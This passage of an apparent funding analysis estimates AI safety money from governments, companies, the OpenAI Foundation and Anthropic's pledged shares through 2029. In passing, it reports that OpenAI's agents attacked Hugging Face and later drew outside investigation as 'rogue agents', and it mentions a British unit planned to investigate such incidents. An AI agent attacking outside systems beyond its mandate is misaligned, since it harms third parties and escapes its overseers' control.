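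A bill in the House of Representatives would make CAISI permanent and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. Even if the bill passes, Congress normally has to provide the money in a separate spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises a draft that gives CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, $1.1 billion, of which Obernolte's $100 million would be about 9%.

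A change of government can also change what an institute does. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name. Officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, Transformer reported. The centre still had its money and kept testing, but outsiders got much less from it. A private donor can change course just as abruptly, but a field with several donors can turn to another, whereas a country usually has only one such institute.

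Security incidents have pushed governments in the other direction. Obernolte made his case for more money in the week that OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Britain announced its extra £120 million two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury must have started preparing the package before the shutdowns, but earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had already put governments under pressure.

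### Do public institutes lose their staff?

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Semafor that the British and American institutes struggle to retain staff, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Berger was arguing that philanthropy should pay for safety work until regulators are ready, so he had some interest in making the claim.

The American evidence is mostly about hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that it is hard to recruit people who can test AI models, because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested hiring talented people for limited "tours of duty", so some turnover would be planned. A Senate bill would widen the government's authority to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

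The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI in April 2026. His is the best-known departure from the centre, and it had nothing to do with pay. Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July, so the centre has kept at least one researcher who could surely earn far more elsewhere.

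Britain's institute has hired well, with senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its technical staff. But the figure of "over 100" counts the people it has recruited, not how many stayed. It has lost at least one very senior person. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, now leads Resolution, a new organisation. Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million, twice the institute's planned budget for 2026/27.

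Private funders lose staff too. Michael Belinsky, who ran Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and so did one of Berger's colleagues. Without turnover rates for the institutes and comparable non-profits, there isn't enough evidence to say that government is worse at keeping staff. It does seem to be worse at hiring them in the United States, partly because CAISI's budget is so small.

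### Company grants and computing time

Companies give fairly little money to outside safety researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's $10 million AI Safety Fund announced its last new grantees in December 2025, and the Forum says it will use the remaining money for narrow, urgent research problems.

In 2026, a joint funding call offered up to $10 million for work on multi-agent safety, which deals with the problems that arise when many AI systems interact. Google DeepMind and Google.org ran the call with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, so part of the money is philanthropic or public. Awards are up to $1 million each and last one to two years. The funders had not announced any winners by November.

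Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, committed $5 million in September 2026. Manifund reports that awards can pay for researchers' hours, conference travel, access to AI models and the time of experts on Mercor's own platform. Part of the $5 million may therefore return to Mercor. Applicants must be in the United States or Britain, and start-ups that sell AI training data can't apply.

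With OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, these newer commitments total about $23 million. Companies may have given less cash than this, because the joint call included other funders, or more, because Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon have not published what they gave to the Alignment Project. Either way, the total is much smaller than Coefficient Giving's.

Nvidia made a much larger gift in October 2026, when it committed computing time valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. If Nvidia spreads it evenly, that is $50 million a year, or more than 60% of the AI Security Institute's planned budget for 2026/27. The gift could matter a great deal to academics, who rarely have enough computing power to experiment on large models. But it can't be used to pay salaries, and it probably costs Nvidia less than $250 million, because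 Nvidia doesn't pay its own profit margin on the chips.

The same caution applies to the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. HM Treasury values them at up to £200 million, twice the £100 million of public money for the lab. The credits are for the companies' own models, and the lab may not use all of them. The lab will work on detecting biological threats, so its budget counts as AI safety funding only under a broad definition.

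### What companies spend on their own safety teams

AI companies probably spend more on their own safety work than on grants to outsiders, but any estimate is very rough. Olson's guess that their safety specialists might fit on one transatlantic flight implies a few hundred people. If 300 specialists each cost $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $300 million, excluding computing. It could plausibly be twice that if the headcount were double, or half that if the cost per person were half. The total also depends on who counts as a safety specialist, since companies could include everyone who works on filtering harmful requests or protecting their networks.

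AI companies' internal spending funds real safety work, some of which only they can do because they have access to unreleased models, but it isn't non-profit funding. The company chooses the research questions, decides whether to publish the results, and can move the team to another project when a competitor gets ahead. Universities and independent groups can't apply for the money. Companies also have a commercial reason to make their products reliable, so much of this spending would happen even if nobody cared about catastrophic risks.

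Outside groups are most useful when a company has to investigate itself. TNW reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two researchers from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on site for six days. OpenAI has far more money than Redwood, but its own staff could not have provided an independent account.

### How much public money there is, and how much there could be by 2029

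Public budgets clearly for AI safety totaled about $105 million in 2026. The table compares them with a generous case for 2029, in which Britain's extra money arrives evenly over three years, Congress gives CAISI the $100 million that Obernolte wants, and AI Forge makes 20 awards a year. It also includes Britain's planned National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents with a budget of £40 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

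| Public body or programme | 2026 | Generous case for 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, including its grants | $80m | $134m |
| CAISI | $10m | $100m |
| AI Forge | Up to $15m | $30m |
| UK National Agentic Security Unit | – | $18m |
| **Sum** | **About $105m** | **About $280m** |

These sums leave out the European Union's AI Office and the institutes of Canada, Japan, Singapore and Australia. If together they spent as much as the bodies in the table, the total would be about $210 million in 2026 and $560 million in the generous case.

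General science budgets are a bigger source of uncertainty, because they can include safety research that isn't labelled as such. The Senate's draft for 2027 gives the NSF $8.8 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the extra $88 million would nearly double the 2026 sum. Defence and intelligence agencies may also fund relevant work that they don't publicise. A reasonable guess for public spending in 2026 is therefore $100–400 million, with most of the range coming from research that nobody has labelled as AI safety.

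No published British or American plan would bring public AI safety funding to $1 billion a year by 2029. Even if ARIA spent its whole £400 million on AI safety in 2029/30, British spending, including the AI Security Institute's, would reach only about $670 million. The entire British AI package of October 2026 is worth a little over £600 million (about $800 million), but it also covers chip design, local business support and medical countermeasures, and much of it will be spread over several years.

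Both governments can find larger sums for AI when they consider it a priority. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* reports that UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the United States has pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in science, even though total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Neither programme is for safety, but together they show that the governments could afford a billion dollars a year.

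A serious AI disaster could change priorities quickly. Britain has already increased its institute's four-year budget by half after a summer of security incidents that killed nobody. But a government would still have to get a new programme through a budget cycle, write eligibility rules and hire staff. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to its first awards. For public money to reach $1 billion a year before 2030, a government would probably have to decide by 2028.

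## The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It could pay for $1 billion of AI safety work a year with less than half a percent of its assets. But OpenAI's shares aren't publicly traded yet, and the foundation has promised to spend only about a tenth of the value of its stake, on purposes that range from Alzheimer's research to cyber defence.

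### How a non-profit came to own a quarter of OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research lab and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The non-profit then did very little for several years. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019 (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, and OpenAI's tax return for that year lists one employee and $4,433 in donations.

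OpenAI wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money, and discussed one with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year. It completed the restructuring in October 2025, and the for-profit became a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that such a company must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects. The non-profit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received shares in it.

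Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company, valued the foundation's shares in the company at about $130 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* gives the stake as 26%. Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the foundation will also get more shares if OpenAI reaches a certain valuation, but he didn't name the figure.

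### What the stake is worth

In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, including the $122 billion they committed in that round. A 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion at that valuation, but the foundation's stake was probably worth less. The new shares issued in return for the $122 billion make up about 14% of the company and dilute existing shareholders. Unless the foundation is protected against dilution, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%, worth about $190 billion.

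The March valuation is the last one OpenAI itself announced. In November, two investors said that the company had raised $11 billion at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, according to Arab 48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC's sources, gives the same valuation but puts the amount raised at $15 billion. At either size, the round was too small to dilute the foundation's stake much further.

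| Valuation of OpenAI | Stake without dilution (26%) | Stake after dilution (about 22%) |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion (March 2026) | $222 billion | $190 billion |
| $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $325 billion | $275 billion |

The foundation also owns rights to receive more shares. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in these rights, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). On paper, the rights were worth almost a fifth as much as the equity, which would roughly offset the dilution in March. But if they are the extra shares that Taylor mentioned, they can't fund any grants until OpenAI reaches the milestone.

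All of these values depend on how a few investors value a company that loses a lot of money. Each $100 billion change in OpenAI's valuation changes the value of the foundation's stake by about $22 billion, nearly as much as the foundation has promised to give in total.

### What it has promised and what it has paid

When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Taylor announced that the foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to two areas, health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". He gave no deadline, and in its most recent statement, from June 2026, the foundation said only that it expects to invest the money "in the years ahead". The $25 billion was 19% of the stake's value when Taylor announced it and is about 9% now, because the stake's value has risen.

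Taylor made the second promise in March 2026, writing in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. The $1 billion covers all of the foundation's programmes, including those for jobs and community groups, and some of it counts towards the $25 billion.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *USD1 billion is not enough* argues that $1 billion is far too little for an organisation with more than $150 billion. It is a tiny share of the endowment, but the foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, so $1 billion would be a 24-fold increase in a little over a year. Few grantmakers could grow much faster than that and still vet their grants carefully.

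Almost none of the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 grant money went to AI safety. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in grants that December to 208 community groups across the United States, which was nearly all the foundation gave that year.

The foundation has moved much faster in 2026. By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months, up from more than $750 million in late September, and had paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a short item based on other news reports. If that is right, and "invest" in the foundation's target means approving grants rather than paying them, it met the target about four months early.

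It is much harder to tell where the billion is going. In April the foundation announced $100 million for life sciences. It has also given community groups another $9.5 million from its first fund and $50 million from a second. The $50 million is divided among 163 non-profits working on local services, arts and journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants. These sums total about $290 million. Other announcements, such as those on public health data and forecasts for small farmers, may explain part of the rest.

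The foundation said in June that it would share the resilience grants "publicly soon". Manifund found no list by 1 November, and the news reports in early December gave new totals only for the foundation as a whole, so outsiders can't check how much has gone to AI safety. If the foundation has approved no resilience grants beyond those it mentioned in June, the programme makes up about 13% of the $1 billion. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 would make that share a quarter.

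### How much of AI resilience is AI safety

The term "AI resilience" was broad from the start. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as everything that could help society through the transition to very advanced AI. That included technical safety, cyber security and economic effects. People betting on Manifold's *Will the OpenAI Non-Profit become a major AI Safety research funder?* disagreed about whether this made safety research one of the non-profit's main areas.

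The programme has since become more specific. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs it, and the foundation has moved most work on jobs into a separate programme. Zaremba lists four parts of his programme in *Resilience in the age of AI*.

The foundation's work on AI model safety clearly counts as AI safety, since it covers alignment research, independent institutions that evaluate models, and public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely. Coefficient Giving funds much the same things, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has acknowledged a substantial overlap between the two funders, TNW reported. If the foundation pays for a project that Coefficient would have funded anyway, total funding for the field grows only if Coefficient spends its money on something else in AI safety.

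Bio-resilience is partly AI safety work. Zaremba worries that AI could help people design pathogens, and he wants to make the necessary materials and expertise harder to get. He also plans to fund protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, which would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.

Cyber-resilience wasn't among the areas that Taylor listed in March, but Zaremba had added it by June. The foundation expects to spend heavily on organisations that can't afford good defences. Protecting a water company from AI-assisted hackers could prevent severe harm, but a general security upgrade for a small charity probably wouldn't, even if the same grant programme paid for both. Zaremba also mentions preparing for the security problems of far more advanced AI, which fits the definition better.

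The fourth part, AI's impact on young people, mostly falls outside what funders in the field call AI safety. It will start with independent research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships.

Zaremba gives no budget for any of the four parts. If half of the $25 billion went to resilience and was split equally among them, each would get about $3.1 billion. Both the half and the equal split are guesses.

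| Yearly spending | $25 billion over 5 years | $25 billion over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Whole commitment | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| AI resilience | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Model safety, bio- and cyber-resilience | $1.9 billion | $940 million |
| Model safety only | $625 million | $310 million |

Even the lowest of these figures would make the foundation one of the largest funders of AI safety. But the $25 billion it has already promised isn't enough to bring the field to $10 billion a year without a lot of money from other donors. If the foundation spent all of it on AI safety in equal parts from 2027 to 2029, and nothing on health, that would be only $8.3 billion a year.

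### A small team with open posts

Manifund could find only three people whom the foundation has publicly named as resilience staff: Zaremba, Divya Siddarth and Dan Wattendorf, who became head of bio-resilience in July. The foundation described the team as "still small" in August. It probably has a few more members, since Michael Belinsky also joined the foundation from Schmidt Sciences in July, and Zaremba thanks 17 people in his essay, although some of them work on other programmes. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI grantmaking teams.

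On 1 November the foundation was advertising 15 jobs, all in San Francisco. Two were in AI resilience, including a programme officer for model safety, who would presumably help choose the grants that matter most to AI safety. The foundation had taken down earlier advertisements for a chief of staff and a director of work on formal methods (mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended), and may have filled or dropped those posts.

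The foundation also has no way for researchers to apply for AI safety funding, so Zaremba's team has to find projects itself or hear about them from people it knows. That works for a few large grants to established groups, but it would be a slow way to find hundreds of small projects.

The health programme is further along. Its leader, Jacob Trefethen, oversaw more than $500 million of grants at Coefficient, and the foundation announced his first $100 million within about a month of announcing his appointment. If money goes first to the programmes ready to spend it, the health programme could receive more than half of the early grants.

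Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September from the US government's AI testing centre. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He joined to help oversee safety at the company, which is separate from choosing grants, but he could also press the foundation to spend more on model safety.

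### Turning shares into cash

The foundation can't pay researchers' salaries in OpenAI shares, and it won't receive dividends to pay them with before 2030 unless the company's finances change substantially. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

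The foundation has paid out several hundred million dollars this year. The money probably came from its stake in OpenAI in some way, since it had almost no other income in 2024. The foundation could sell shares privately to investors. At the November valuation, $1 billion is less than 0.4% of its stake, and it would have had little trouble finding a buyer in March, when investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI.

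Larger private sales would be harder. OpenAI wanted up to $30 billion in the November round and had raised about half of that. If the foundation had tried to sell $10 billion of shares at the same time, it would have competed with the company for the same investors. A big sale by the foundation, which controls OpenAI, might also worry investors and push the price down.

Borrowing against its shares would mainly help the foundation start spending before a listing, without selling any shares first. A $5 billion loan would be less than 2% of the value of the stake, so a lender would have plenty of security even if OpenAI's valuation fell by half. But the foundation would owe interest on the loan while its shares paid it nothing, and it would eventually have to sell some of them to repay the loan.

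Investors expect OpenAI to list on the stock market in 2027. Existing shareholders usually have to wait about six months after a listing before they can sell (the lock-up period). If OpenAI listed in mid-2027 with a six-month lock-up, the foundation could start selling around the beginning of 2028, which leaves two years before 2030. Postponing the listing by a year would halve that time. At the November valuation, the foundation could raise $10 billion a year by selling less than 4% of its stake annually.

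The foundation may face other limits on what it can sell. Taylor did not explain in either announcement how the foundation will raise cash or whether it needs anyone's permission to sell.

The law probably doesn't require the OpenAI Foundation to give away a minimum share of its assets each year. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% annually, but public charities don't. Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still counts as a public charity. If regulators disagreed, the 5% requirement would come to more than $8 billion a year, based on the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025.

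## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, employee gifts and founders' pledges

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Unlike OpenAI's shares, Anthropic's now have a public price, and charities that receive them will soon be able to sell them to anyone. The company, its staff and its founders have set aside or promised roughly 3 billion shares for good causes, worth about $364 billion at the latest price. But most of those shares still belong to an Anthropic subsidiary or to people who haven't given them away yet.

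### The listing and the share price

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70–78 range it had given investors. Canelakes reports that it sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* puts the proceeds at $93.5 billion, probably because it includes the extra 15% that banks can usually sell when demand is strong. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which counts shares owed to employees and option holders as well as existing shares. The Tech Portal values the existing shares alone at about $1.1 trillion.

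The share price has moved a lot since then. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November. They then rose to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and closed that day at $121.04. Between that low and the high eight days later, the paper value of the 3 billion charitable shares rose by about $145 billion, almost 80 times what funders expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

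The charitable pools became so big because Anthropic's share price rose. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025, $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 in May 2026. If an employee promised 10,000 shares in March 2025, they were worth about $56,000 then and are worth $1.2 million now, before any contribution from the company.

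Analysts disagree about what the shares are worth. Morningstar estimates their fair value at $92, Baird's target is $125 and Melius Research's two-year target is $155. Anthropic roughly broke even in the third quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. The Tech Portal also reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. That is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing very fast to pay for these commitments. If growth stalled, the share price would fall and the charitable pools would shrink with it.

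### The Public Benefit Fund

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $102 billion at the 3 December close. Its stake was 5% of the company on 30 June, fully diluted, and fell to about 4.7% when Anthropic sold shares in November.

Anthropic announced the fund a month before the listing. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that most of the company's work for the public takes place inside the business, including safety research, biomedical research and discounts for non-profits. These also have commercial value. The fund is meant for things that don't fit inside a company, such as large donations to traditional non-profits or direct payments to particular groups of people. The one problem Anthropic discusses at any length is AI's effect on workers, where it thinks "bolder approaches may be needed".

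The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a tax-exempt charity, which is unusual for a pool of charitable money. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. A charity would have to use its money for charitable purposes, while a company can also invest in a business or send money to people who aren't poor. The disadvantage is that, unlike an employee who gives to a donor-advised fund, Anthropic hasn't really parted with the shares, because it still owns the company that holds them. Outsiders will need to see the fund's rules to know how firmly Anthropic is committed to giving the money away.

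Anthropic hasn't named anyone to run the fund, but has promised more information about its governance in the coming months. Unless Anthropic sets up a separate board, its own directors will control the fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have five independent trustees, elects four of the seven directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise among the subjects in which the trustees should have expertise. The fund has no say in how Anthropic is run because its shares carry no votes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that they become ordinary voting shares when the fund sells them.

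The gift of shares still needed stockholders' approval when Anthropic announced it on 18 October. Eight days later, the company submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before a listing. According to Canelakes, Anthropic reported there that it had contributed the 846.8 million shares, which suggests that the stockholders have approved the gift.

Anthropic's board may also add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. Canelakes, citing TechCrunch, gives the baseline as the $83 offer price. If so, the first threshold is about $124.50 a share, 3% above the 3 December close. Reaching it would allow the board to add about 340 million shares, worth about $42 billion.

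The board doesn't have to add anything, though, and Anthropic has yet to publish the detailed rules, such as whether a single day above the threshold would be enough. The next threshold could be $166 (the first threshold plus another 50% of the baseline) or about $187 (50% above the first threshold).

The fund has announced no grants and no timetable for them. News reports often mention it alongside $200 million to study and address AI's effects on workers, but that sum seems to be the company's own money, since Anthropic described it as "already committed" when it announced the fund. The $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area also seems to be the company's own, as a spokesperson said it did not come from the fund.

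### The employee match

Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of company shares to charity. It gives three shares for each one donated by an early employee, and one for each share donated by a later hire. The plan, as quoted by Protos, applies the one-to-one rate to anyone whose offer letter is dated 17 May 2024 or later, so most people who joined in the second half of 2024 get the lower rate. Anthropic matches gifts of up to half of an early employee's stock and up to a quarter of a later hire's.

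The rate and the limit together make a big difference. If an early employee with 100,000 shares gives away half of them, the company adds another 150,000, so charities receive 200,000 shares, twice the employee's original holding. A later hire with the same holding can give 25,000 shares, and the company adds 25,000, for a total of 50,000.

Canelakes quotes an estimate by TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion from the company, at $95 a share. One can work out from these two sums how much comes from each group. If early staff pledged *E* billion dollars and later hires *L* billion, then:

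- *E* + *L* = 23 (what employees pledged)
- 3*E* + *L* = 53 (what the company adds)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 2*E* = 30, so early staff pledged about $15 billion and later hires about $8 billion.

| At $95 a share | Employees' own shares | Company's match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early staff (three to one) | $15bn (158m shares) | $45bn (474m shares) | $60bn |
| Later hires (one to one) | $8bn (84m shares) | $8bn (84m shares) | $16bn |
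| **Sum** | **$23bn (242m shares)** | **$53bn (558m shares)** | **$76bn** |

Early staff therefore account for almost four-fifths of the money. At the 3 December price, the total would be about $97 billion. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part, so participants have pledged shares now worth about $11 million on average, although the median is surely much lower.

Employees probably choose where most of the $97 billion goes, because companies that match gifts usually send the match to the recipient the employee chose. A few hundred early employees would then direct more charitable money than most large foundations have.

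The estimate is for pledges, and the company owes its match only when an employee donates vested shares (shares the employee has fully earned). Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for gifts that employees made in August 2026 and matched them in October with about 28 million shares. The employees' own gifts came to 9–28 million shares, depending on how many of the donors were early staff. Charities and donor-advised funds therefore received 37–56 million shares from that round, worth $4.5–6.8 billion at the 3 December price. This is 5–7% of what staff and the company are expected to give, but several times as much as all AI safety funding in 2026.

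The match costs Anthropic no cash. As Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, other shareholders pay for it. If employees give everything they have pledged, the new shares will dilute them by about 3%. Investors knew about the plan when they bought, but a later board might want to make the terms less generous for new staff, as Anthropic already did in 2024.

Voting power also gives employees a reason to pledge, apart from charity. Anthropic gives staff a special class of shares that have no cash value but carry votes on certain matters. According to thezvi, an employee's number of votes is almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged.

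### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised 80% of their shares to philanthropy. This is the largest of the Anthropic pools and the least certain. The amended prospectus lists 241 million to 245 million shares for each founder, including some stock options. That is 1.70 billion shares in total, so the pledge covers about 1.36 billion.

Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge on 26 October at the May price for private investors. The same shares were worth about $112 billion by the listing and about $165 billion on 3 December, though the founders had promised nothing more since October.

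In its filing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could back out without facing a lawsuit, though doing so would be embarrassing. The founders have not said when they will give, how much each year, or to whom. They could give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other means.

There are some reasons to expect the founders to give a lot anyway. A founder who gave the full 80% would still have nearly $6 billion. Founders often hold on to their stock for fear of losing control of the company, but these founders could give and still keep control. A special share gives the seven of them 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and Sataua notes that each can help decide how to use it as long as they keep 2% of the shares they held at the listing. They also repeated the promise in a document that investors and journalists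 were certain to read closely.

Earlier tech donors have a less encouraging record. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He thinks people made rich by AI may feel more urgency than earlier donors because they expect both great danger and great benefits from the technology. That seems plausible, but a founder who thinks the company itself is the best way to reduce the danger may want to hold the shares for longer.

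According to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, Anthropic said in October that roughly 20% of its shares would go to public purposes, counting those in the new fund. The individual pools add up to slightly less, with 5% in the fund, about 8% in the founders' pledge, and just under 5% in the employees' shares and the match. Employees' gifts from earlier years may explain the difference. Without the founders' pledge, which is revocable, the total would be only about 10–12%.

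### When the shares can reach the market

Most people who held Anthropic shares before the listing can't sell them yet because of a lock-up period, which has several stages.

| Date | Who can sell |
|---|---|
| From 19 November 2026 | Employees other than the founders, up to 10% of their holdings |
| By 17 May 2027, or sooner after first-quarter results | Most other holders; founders, part of their shares |
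| By 18 November 2027, or sooner after third-quarter results | Founders and holders of more than 0.5% of the company |

About 3.6 billion shares can be sold before the main lock-up ends. The 10% that employees can sell early could produce some large gifts this winter. If they donated a tenth of the stock they have pledged and the company matched it, charities would receive nearly $10 billion at the 3 December price. They will probably give much less, because many employees are getting cash from their shares for the first time and will want to pay taxes or buy a house. The Associated Press reports that many of them can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring.

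The donor-advised funds that received shares in August may also have to wait until May, since they held their shares before the listing. The Public Benefit Fund owns far more than 0.5% of Anthropic, so unless it has an exemption, it can't sell until late 2027.

Founders could give some cash sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for existing holders to sell shares at $25.91. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the company's chief executive and president, were among the sellers, and their proceeds aren't subject to any lock-up.

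Charities will need time to sell even after the lock-ups end. The 3 billion shares are about three times as many as Anthropic sold in the listing, which was the largest ever. Selling them all within a few months would probably push the price down. If the holders sold evenly from late 2027 to late 2029, they would need to sell as many shares as Anthropic sold in its listing about every eight months, while competing for buyers with employees and early investors.

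### How the pools change with the share price

Since all the pools are held in shares, a fall in the share price reduces the value of each by the same percentage. The table shows their value at $50, at the offer price and at $125, which is just above the price at which the board could enlarge the Public Benefit Fund. The figures assume that employees give everything they have pledged.

| Pool | Shares | At $50 | At $83 | At $125 |
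|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847m | $42bn | $70bn | $106bn |
| Employees' own shares | 242m | $12bn | $20bn | $30bn |
| Company's match | 558m | $28bn | $46bn | $70bn |
| Founders' pledge | 1,361m | $68bn | $113bn | $170bn |
| **Total** | **3,008m** | **$150bn** | **$250bn** | **$376bn** |
| Possible addition to the fund | 340m | – | – | $42bn |

A price of $50 would be almost 60% below the price on 3 December, but it is plausible, because it is still nearly twice what investors paid in February 2026. At that price the employees' shares and the match would be worth $40 billion, far more than AI safety organisations have ever received. So a falling share price alone probably won't prevent a large increase in AI safety funding. The increase depends more on whether the donors give their shares away before 2030, and whether they choose AI safety.

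A crash would still cause problems for organisations that had already expanded. A charity that had hired people because a donor had promised it 100,000 shares would have $12.1 million to pay them at the 3 December price, but $5 million if the price fell to $50. Donors can protect grantees by selling the shares as soon as they can and putting the money in safer investments, but they then miss any further rise. Anthropic's shares rose more than twentyfold in under two years, so some donors will be reluctant to sell.

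Anthropic's share price is also likely to be high when AI safety looks most urgent. If the company's models improve quickly, its revenue and share price should rise, and more people will worry about what the models can do. Donors would then have more money and more reason to spend it on safety. But a serious accident could make safety work look more valuable while wiping out much of the wealth meant to fund it.

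### Which causes these donors favour

Anthropic's own gifts have so far gone mostly to causes other than AI safety. Besides the $200 million for research on workers and the $50 million for Bay Area non-profits, it has pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers at non-profits to help them use AI. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money went to a food bank, two organisations that help homeless people and a firefighters' toy programme.

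Of these four commitments, the closest to AI safety funding is $40 million this year for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. It is about 9% of the total, and Canelakes classes it as policy spending rather than charity. The Public Benefit Fund couldn't make a similar gift, because Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but the fund could still pay for policy research.

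Anthropic may still consider safety important. It pays for safety research from its own budget and can use the results. But a $100 billion fund owned by a safety-minded company won't necessarily go mainly to independent safety groups. The fund's first large programme is more likely to be for people who lose their jobs.

The founders have said more about inequality than about AI safety when explaining their pledge. Dario Amodei described the pledge in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". According to the Associated Press, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. The planned gift may partly be an attempt to improve relations with an administration that has often been hostile to Anthropic.

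Some founders also have a long-standing interest in effective altruism or similar ideas. Jared Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, discussed which charitable causes could do the most good during a car journey. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, so the family's gifts could plausibly go to global health or to AI safety.

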